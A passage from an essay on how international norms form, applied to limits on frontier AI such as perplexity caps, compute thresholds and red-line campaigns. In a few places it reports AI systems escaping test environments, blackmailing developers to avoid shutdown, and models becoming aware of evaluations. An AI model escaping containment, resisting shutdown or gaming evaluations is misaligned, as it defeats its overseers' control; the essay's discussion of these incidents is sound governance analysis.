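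Clarity doesn't guarantee obedience, either. The 1936 rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships were quite precise, but they broke down within months of war breaking out in 1939. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's comparison of wartime restraint, discussed in a later section, starts from cases like that.

### Rules written before anyone has used the technology

A norm for transformative AI would have to describe conduct that mostly hasn't happened yet. A doctoral study of innovative warfare argues that rules written this early usually lack both detail and agreement, and the First World War provides evidence of both problems.

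The rule on gas shows this lack of detail. Governments promised at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. They had shells in mind. In October 1914, German guns at Neuve-Chapelle fired shells that held both shrapnel and an irritant chemical, so spreading gas was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened several thousand cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the opposing trenches. Germany's defenders could argue that a cylinder isn't a projectile. Britain released gas from its own cylinders that September.

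Alfred Mahan, an American delegate and naval officer who refused to support the gas declaration, had foreseen this difficulty. He objected that nobody had a working gas shell yet, so governments would be voting without knowing what the weapon could do.

The lack of agreement is clearer in the case of aerial bombing. The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, after an American delegate, William Crozier, argued that the technology might one day become accurate enough to be humane. When governments renewed the ban in 1907, Germany, France and Russia declined to sign. Because the ban applied only in wars where every belligerent had accepted it, it restrained nobody in 1914.

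But the German army wanted to break a stalemate and might well have used gas under any wording, so the loophole explains its excuse better than its decision. One counterexample is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which governments agreed to before any army had used them widely in battle. Prototypes existed by then, so the drafters could describe the weapon. They also covered lasers that had blinding as their sole combat function "or as one of their combat functions", which closes the sort of gap that the 1899 wording left open. The difference seems to be how much the drafters knew about the weapon they were banning.

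### When vague wording is the better start

Waiting for that knowledge may mean having no rule at all, and governments often agree on a general goal before they can agree on specific limits. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised to protect the ozone layer but did not commit to cutting the chemicals that destroy it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The Vienna Convention had given them a reason to keep meeting and a place to bring new evidence. A treaty that required specific cuts would probably have failed in 1985, when several large producers opposed them.

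The 1992 climate treaty shows the risk of relying on vague wording. Governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but more than thirty years later they still disagree about how much each country must cut its emissions.

The ozone negotiations had three advantages: the parties kept meeting, chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a country that cheated for a year or two gained little. Under those conditions, vague wording is a sensible start. It is a poor start when a single breach could be decisive or the danger may arrive before the second round of talks, because actors who interpret the same words differently will find out only when one of them acts. A middle option is to state the direction vaguely but decide at the outset who will make the rule more precise and by when. The signers of the Paris Call set no such deadline.

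### OpenAI's proposed limits

The best test of these ideas in AI is a proposal from the end of November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limiting the capability of superintelligence to keep people in control. They offer two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that progress past each capability threshold should require a demonstration that "sufficient safeguards are in place". Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman want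 the limits even for well-behaved systems, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the two principles taken alone. Jurkovich's minimum for a norm is that it can be used to identify a violator, and an outsider could not do that with these principles because the words "evolving" and "sufficient" leave the decision to whoever applies them. A limit that moves also loses some of the benefit of a focal point, because each time it moves the actors have to find the new line and trust each other to find the same one.

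OpenAI's chief scientist had already made a more definite proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Its loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

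L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. Developers take the measurement after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text.

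Pachocki chose it because he regards most of modern AI as a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this one process. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central paragraph. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, another name for loss, reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that currently read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

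This is much closer to a norm because it has an actor, an action and a condition for going further. But Pachocki didn't set the limit itself. He forecast that surprises would come between 0.68 and 0.70, without claiming that this is the right place to stop. Nothing about those numbers would lead two laboratories to choose them independently. If they are natural logarithms per token, they correspond to a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 2.5 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

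A number also has to mean the same thing to everyone. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 2 per token and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other splits it into 160 tokens, its loss is 1.25 per token and its perplexity is 3.5, so it would look far closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes most of the difference, and OpenAI employees soon replied that such adjustments weren't hard. The laboratories would also need to agree on the test text, because that choice still affects the result.

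### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The model figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

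| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. A low loss is therefore a good reason to worry about a model, though a model with a higher loss may be just as capable.

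His second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that they could adjust training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. For instance, a developer might leave text like that in the test out of pretraining. Davidmanheim concedes that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

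The third drawback is that if only pretraining counted, honest companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore make models more dangerous even if everyone obeyed it. The 1899 wording had a similar gap, since countries that had promised not to fire gas shells could still release gas from cylinders.

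Kaplan works for a competitor and used an in-house capability scale, but an outside commentator drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph before Kaplan replied. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later, and attributed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to other methods. The best evidence for Pachocki is in the same graph, where pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and made what Mowshowitz describes as a huge leap by GPT-6.2. Perplexity may therefore track current progress better than it tracked progress in 2024, when the models in Kaplan's most striking comparison were new or in training.

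Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, with good reason, because companies under a cap would invest heavily in whatever the cap left unrestricted. Halving the speed would still be of some use to a norm of pacing, but calling the cap a limit would be misleading because capability would keep rising.

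Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He includes the last because his main aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His package covers more of the danger than perplexity does, but it is harder to state in a sentence, and a developer that passes two tests and fails the third will want to argue about how much each test should count. This is the problem Franck saw with careful rules, and Kaplan would address part of it by putting outside auditors inside the laboratories.

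### Thresholds on computing power

Lawmakers had already tried a different measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

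A rule based on computing power has a great advantage because a developer can work out the figure before training begins, and the (calculation) doesn't depend on how anyone divides up a test passage. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 16 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold.

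But the connection between computing power and capability keeps changing. As Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was written for. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws relied too heavily on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining leads to more advanced AI. Caputo argued partly that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's recent figures contradict, but the warning about the laws has held up. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a rule that began at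 10²⁶ would have missed them.

| Measure | When the developer knows the figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | After training | Abilities that nobody thought to test |

A capability score comes closest to measuring what people worry about, but it is available last, once the model exists and someone could steal or use it. The score is also accurate only if the model performs as well as it can on the test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which may be the best argument for keeping a measurement taken early in training.

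A threshold is usable only if rival developers applying it to the same model would reach the same answer, early enough to stop. A developer also shouldn't be able to stay under it by a trick without giving up real capability. None of the three measures meets all these requirements, so the most promising rule probably combines them, counting a model as over the limit if it crosses the threshold on any one measure. A developer would then have to stay under all three thresholds at once. The European law similarly lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, which catches more cases but makes the rule less predictable.

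Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic announced a different kind of rule on the same day as OpenAI's essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The number 14 is as arbitrary as 0.69, but everyone counts days the same way. People would instead argue about what counts as a new frontier model and what counts as using it to improve future ones, and outsiders would still need a way to verify compliance.

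A limit meant to be temporary also has to specify what would end it, and the wording of OpenAI's proposal is weakest on this point. Pachocki's milestone, a successor to today's monitors, describes something researchers could build, but he doesn't propose who would decide that it works. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a company that reached the limit would have to stop indefinitely or declare its own safeguards sufficient, and its rivals would have no agreed way to tell whether that declaration broke the rule.

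## How new norms are promoted, and why many fail

A clear, measurable limit on AI can still fail if nobody persuades governments and companies that crossing it would be wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink find that most successful new norms have had determined norm entrepreneurs and an organisation for them to work from. For example, they trace the rule that armies do not attack medics to Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman.

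In June 1859 Dunant reached the Italian town of Castiglione just after the nearby battle of Solferino, which had killed or wounded tens of thousands of men. The armies had far too few doctors, so he helped the townspeople nurse soldiers from both sides. Three years later he published *A Memory of Solferino* at his own expense and sent copies to rulers and ministers across Europe. In it he described soldiers dying untended as something governments could prevent, by preparing volunteers in peacetime and agreeing to protect whoever treated the wounded. Scholars call this *framing*, choosing words that lead people to see a familiar misfortune as a wrong that somebody ought to put right.

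The book alone would probably have changed little. Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a Geneva charity, read it and helped form a committee of five, including Dunant, in February 1863. The committee, which became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), brought together delegates from sixteen states that October. In August 1864, twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention. Commanders had regarded captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, so the founders had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Reciprocity probably helped, since a general who spared the enemy's doctors could hope the enemy would spare his.

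Like Dunant, the Naples surgeon Ferdinando Palasciano argued that armies should treat the wounded as neutral. He made this argument in 1861, but he had no committee like Dunant's to support him.

### Harms that persuade strangers

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, found that campaigns are best at winning support across borders and cultures when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially if a short causal chain connects the harm to whoever is responsible. The chain is very short for a landmine, because a soldier buries it and a child steps on it. A campaigner who blames a child's hunger on the terms of an international loan has to explain several steps, and the lender can dispute each one. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns for legal equality of opportunity also do well.

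This account might explain why women's suffrage eventually spread around the world and temperance, the campaign against alcohol, did not. Many of the same people organised both. Suffrage was a simple demand for equality that a parliament could meet by changing a law. Temperance campaigners opposed drinking, which mainly hurt the drinker, who had usually chosen to drink.

Temperance campaigners also talked about innocent victims, which complicates the comparison. In the United States they promoted their cause as "home protection" for wives and children, and campaigners persuaded several countries, including Finland and the United States, to ban alcohol for more than a decade. Later events provide better evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against drinking and smoking suddenly grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke. The products had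 not changed, but people now knew that they harmed bystanders who had not chosen the risk.

### Attaching a new norm to an old one

Richard Price, another political scientist, doubts that the nature of a harm explains much. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argues that gas was no more terrible than other weapons that armies kept using. It caused only about one per cent of military deaths in the First World War. He attributes the taboo partly to gas's resemblance to poison, which soldiers had long despised as treacherous and which the laws of war already forbade. Once people thought of gas as a kind of poison, they could condemn it without a new argument. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments renounced the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases".

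Somebody had to make that connection. At The Hague in 1899, delegates dealt with poison in one document and gas shells in another. Similarly, campaigners against the cutting of girls' genitals made little headway while they called it "female circumcision", because many people approve of circumcising boys. They won far more support after they connected it to established human rights norms by renaming it "female genital mutilation" and campaigning against it as violence against women.

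In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of South-East Asia, Amitav Acharya concludes that local leaders accept foreign ideas more readily when they can adapt them to beliefs they already hold. He calls this adaptation *localisation*. Around 1990, Australia, Canada and the Soviet Union suggested that Asia needed a security organisation like the one that had brought together the two sides of the Cold War in Europe. The members of ASEAN, South-East Asia's association of states, feared that outsiders would dominate such an organisation. They kept the underlying idea, that rivals should discuss security together, but adapted it into a forum with ASEAN at the centre and no binding rules. In 1998, when Thailand proposed that members openly discuss each other's internal affairs, most refused because the proposal conflicted with their norm of non-interference.

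Localisation makes agreement easier but can conceal disagreement. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 endorsed keeping AI under human control but also insisted that every country has an equal right to develop it. A Western campaigner might endorse human control as a reason to slow AI development, while a Chinese official could read the two principles together as a reason for other countries to stop restricting China's access to chips.

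### Experts as promoters

Some norms begin among specialists, with little public campaigning. Political scientists use the term *epistemic community* for a network of experts who share a theory and a policy goal. The main example in Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) is nuclear arms control. Around 1960, a small group of American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, argued that enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. They worried especially about missile defences, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get past the defences.

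Several of these experts advised President Kennedy, and some argued with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin was indignant that anyone could object to a country defending itself. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Adler credits the experts with giving both sides a shared idea of what to negotiate about. Soviet leaders had other motives too, since defences were expensive and American technology was ahead, so it is hard to tell how much the theory changed their minds.

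Experts can also influence policy by taking jobs in government. Finnemore and Sikkink recount that during the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and fill them with other ecologists. Professional training can also lead experts to resist new norms. World Bank economists resisted norms on poverty and basic needs partly because they couldn't put numbers on many of the costs and benefits.

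Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, urge AI researchers to follow the nuclear example. They also acknowledge the important difference that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. A researcher who favours a limit may therefore work for a company that would lose money from it.

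AI already has something like Pugwash. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They reached this position well before most campaigners did, but their agreement doesn't bind their governments.

### Why many proposals never get a campaign

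Failed norms are hard to study because they leave less of a record than successful ones. Paul Kowert and Jeffrey Legro complained in 1996 that scholars were choosing to study norms that had worked, which makes success look more common and easier to explain than it is. The subject has since gained some recognition, including a chapter by Zoltán Búzás in Gholiagha and colleagues' handbook.

Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines causes that activists passed over. She found that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups and sympathetic governments follow their lead, so a problem that the gatekeepers ignore rarely gets a campaign, however serious it is. For example, children born of wartime rape are as vulnerable as any group Keck and Sikkink had in mind, but no leading organisation made them a priority, partly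 because the issue did not clearly belong to either the groups working on sexual violence or those working on children.

A proposed norm that fails at first sometimes succeeds later. Sweden and several other governments proposed a ban on cluster bombs in the 1970s, when public anger was mostly about napalm. In 1980 governments agreed to restrict incendiary weapons such as napalm but did nothing about cluster bombs. A large group of states banned cluster bombs in 2008.

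### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The effort to oppose autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, could easily have failed like many others. A few roboticists and philosophers founded a group to oppose them in 2009, but the issue attracted little attention until Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and several of its leaders had worked on the landmine campaign.

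Campaigners against killer robots followed the approach that had worked on landmines, forming a broad coalition to demand a ban and emphasising the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) calls the weapons "the number one future threat to civilians". More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers also signed an open letter warning of a military AI arms race (Sauer, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, 2016).

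But autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared them with landmines and blinding lasers, and predicted that the campaign was unlikely to get a binding treaty from the forum it had chosen, because it had copied earlier successes too closely. A treaty can define a mine and an army can destroy it, but autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any drone, missile or gun. Armies also want autonomy much more than they ever wanted blinding lasers, which had hardly any military value.

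Campaigners said that autonomous weapons were unlawful because they could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, which tied the cause to a central rule of the laws of war. But Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this implies the weapons will be acceptable once they can tell the difference. They would put human dignity first, and object to a machine deciding to kill any person, even a lawful target. They would also stop seeking a ban on a category of weapon and instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in selecting and attacking targets, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, Rosert's institute in Hamburg.

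That phrase has since become common. The forum was a harder problem, because governments have discussed the weapons since 2013 mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Their experts made little progress. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) identifies few results beyond eleven guiding principles from 2019.

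The convention's review conference in November 2026 was a chance to begin negotiating a treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for binding rules, and 98 states supported such rules or were at least open to negotiating, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If all 98 are parties to the convention, that would be about three quarters of its 128 members. The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final text, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

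On 21 November, after 13 years of talks, the conference told its experts to spend two more years drawing up "an instrument". Governments will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss chairman called the decision a significant step forward, and the negotiators interviewed for NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) considered it better than nothing. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

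Rosert and Sauer predicted this result, but it doesn't show that every part of their diagnosis was right, because Russia could have blocked a treaty based on human dignity as easily as one based on protecting civilians. The result does suggest that the campaign copied the landmine strategy incompletely. When the same forum agreed to only weak limits on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could still do that, but probably without the United States and Russia.

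### What the campaigns on advanced AI are asking for

Campaigners on advanced AI make several different demands and don't all emphasise the same harms. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation of people, including children. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments. Using those commitments is shrewd because a company can't easily call a limit unreasonable after adopting it as policy. But with less than a month left, governments are far from meeting the deadline. Even the signers of the Paris Call did not agree on any common limits.

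In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter statement. Its signers, who ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Their concerns included economic obsolescence, loss of control and human extinction. The demand extends a norm that people already accept for medicines, that the maker must show that a product is safe before selling it. The institute's president made a similar comparison in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), where he called for licences and asked governments to treat AI like "every other industry". The comparison is only partly persuasive, because drug companies have clinical trials and nobody has yet devised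 an equivalent for superintelligence.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took a different approach on 7 September 2026, when he asked the countries that develop AI or supply the industry to agree on red lines. In his speech to the Human Rights Council, described in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented AI as a threat to human rights, which governments already have a duty to protect. He also identified who was responsible, saying that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI". His examples of AI that is too powerful were systems that escape their testing environments or blackmail developers to avoid being switched off.

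Later that month, civil society groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which calls for limits on recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. The harm here is less direct than in Türk's examples. The signers argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. They build on a call for human control that a group of national leaders had signed that week, and on the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that people shouldn't judge their own case. They say that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, so governments should turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify.

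The coalition behind these ideas is unusually broad. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. But a teachers' union and a group worried about extinction may want different things from the same declaration. The landmine campaigners could state their demand in three words, "ban landmines now", whereas a government that wants to satisfy AI campaigners has to choose between licences, red lines, a limit on self-improvement and a ban on superintelligence. Some campaigners also want a general moratorium on frontier AI, as the title of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* shows.

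### Whether AI harms are too abstract

Keck and Sikkink's findings are a good reason to doubt that public campaigns will produce a norm on advanced AI. The worst harms haven't happened, so they have no identifiable victims, and the causal chain is long. A company automates its research, the research produces a system nobody can control, and the system then hurts people. A sceptic can reject any of those steps. Campaigners against autonomous weapons still don't have a treaty, even though a drone hunting a person is much easier to picture.

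Campaigners answer that recent incidents have made the danger concrete. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that fifteen state attorneys general demanded that evidence of the incident be kept, and that more than one laboratory has published evaluations in which models did something like blackmail. In September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

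The incidents do shorten the causal chain. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test OpenAI ran, so it is clear who was responsible. But the victim was a business rather than a child, and nobody was physically hurt. The blackmail took place in evaluations. Aguirre's mention of parents who fear for their children's lives is closer to what moves people, but that fear may lead to rules on the products children use and not on AI self-improvement.

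A campaign doesn't always need past victims. The ban on blinding lasers didn't depend on them, because anyone could imagine going blind. But armies had little interest in those lasers, whereas the leading AI companies and their governments badly want more capable AI.

The campaign against nuclear testing may be a closer parallel. In the late 1950s the arms race was remote from most people's lives, but parents could understand that fallout from nuclear tests was getting into milk. Scientists in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found rising levels of radioactive strontium-90. Public alarm helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. But they kept testing underground, and the arms race continued. Campaigners who rely on AI escapes to alarm the public could likewise win strict containment rules.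 Those rules would be well worth having, but companies could keep automating their research under them.

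## How norms spread from a few states to most

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that campaigners can spread a norm from a few governments to most without campaigning in every country, which they can seldom afford to do. Before the norm reaches a tipping point, hardly any government adopts it unless a movement at home demands it. Afterwards, governments adopt it faster, and many do so without such a movement because other governments already have.

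### Two cascades

Women's suffrage is the best-documented case. In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, demanded the vote for women. By 1930 twenty countries had granted it, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink take these figures from the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who found that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. After 1930, some countries did so without that pressure.

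The rate at which countries adopted women's suffrage rose from about one every four years to more than two a year, roughly a tenfold increase. But the slow period includes the 45 years before New Zealand became the first to adopt it, in 1893. Measured from 1893, the rate rose only four- or fivefold. The fast period also included a world war and the start of decolonisation. Japanese women got the vote in 1945 under American occupation, and India wrote universal suffrage into its constitution of 1950. Both governments were following what had become the standard elsewhere, but neither was simply a settled government copying another.

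The landmine ban spread much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty at the Ottawa conference that December, so support doubled in seven months. Most of those governments had not yet bound themselves to destroy their mines. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified at once, and the treaty did not get the 40 ratifications it needed to take effect until September 1998. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December 1997, but that was when it opened for signature.

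Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that France and Britain, which both produced land mines, may have helped set off this cascade by backing the treaty in mid-1997. Voters in both countries had just replaced their governments, so domestic politics probably mattered at least as much as the example of other countries.

### Why governments join

Finnemore and Sikkink think governments give in to this kind of peer pressure because they want legitimacy and esteem, and want to conform. Legitimacy helps abroad, since other states are wary of rogue states, and at home, since citizens judge their government partly by what other countries do and say. A government with shaky authority should therefore be quicker to adopt an international norm.

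Conformity is the wish to show that one belongs. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard everyone else in the room give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line gave the same answer about a third of the time. Esteem concerns what leaders think of themselves as well as what others think of them, so campaigners often publicise the gap between a particular leader's words and actions. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz, who argued that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less sure of its standing as a political leader.

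There is less evidence for these motives than for the cascades. Asch studied individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that it is hard to generalise from individual psychology to states. All three motives would also lead governments to join when others join, but so would offers of aid or threats to restrict trade from rich countries.

A government can also satisfy all three motives just by signing an agreement. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years and reported in 2002 that those that had ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than otherwise expected. A growing number of adherents therefore does not guarantee compliance.

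### How one reluctant state can stop a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of cascades in 1978. Each actor has a threshold, the number of others who must adopt a practice before that actor will. Suppose ten states are considering a norm. State A will adopt it alone, B will adopt it once one other state has, C once two have, and so on up to J, which waits for all nine others. In a second version, D waits for four states instead of three.

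| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, first version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold, second version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If n states have adopted the norm, the next round's total is the number of states whose threshold is n or less. In the first version, the total goes 1, 2, 3 and so on, until all ten states have adopted the norm. In the second, it stops at 3, because D and E will each adopt only after four other states have. One state's slightly greater reluctance reduces the final total from ten to three.

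A survey of the ten governments would hardly have shown the difference, because the average threshold is 4.5 in one version and 4.6 in the other. This makes cascades hard to forecast, and it may be why Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars cannot specify in advance when a norm will tip. For the same reason, a small concession to the right state can have a large effect. If an ally persuaded D to adopt the norm after three others had, the remaining six would follow.

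For some norms, each new adherent may make the next one less willing to join, contrary to the model's assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that holds out gains from everyone else's restraint. If all but one of the leading AI developers slowed down, the last might have more to gain from carrying on than it did during the race. For a cascade to finish, fear of blame would have to grow faster than that temptation.

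### An experiment with committed minorities

Damon Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues tested a related idea in an experiment published in *Science* in 2018. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round the computer paired players at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both players proposed a name for it, winning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer, but each group soon settled on a single name.

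The researchers then added confederates who always proposed a different name and made up between about 15 and 35 per cent of a group. The old name survived when confederates were less than roughly a quarter of the group, but at about a quarter or above, most or all of the group switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

This is good evidence that tipping points exist, because the researchers controlled the size of the minority instead of studying past campaigns that had worked. The figure of a quarter is less certain. Baronchelli notes that modelling has suggested a lower threshold, and in the team's own model the threshold depends on how many past rounds the players take into account.

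There are better reasons not to apply the figure to states. The players were playing a pure coordination game, in which nobody cared which name won and nobody could gain by being the only one to refuse it. Every player counted equally, but a quarter of the UN's 193 members could be 49 states with no advanced AI laboratory. The confederates never wavered, but a government that champions a norm may lose the next election. A state that dislikes a norm also knows who is promoting it and can form a group of its own.

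### Whether a third of states is enough

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. A third was about 20 states in 1930 and about 60 in 1997.

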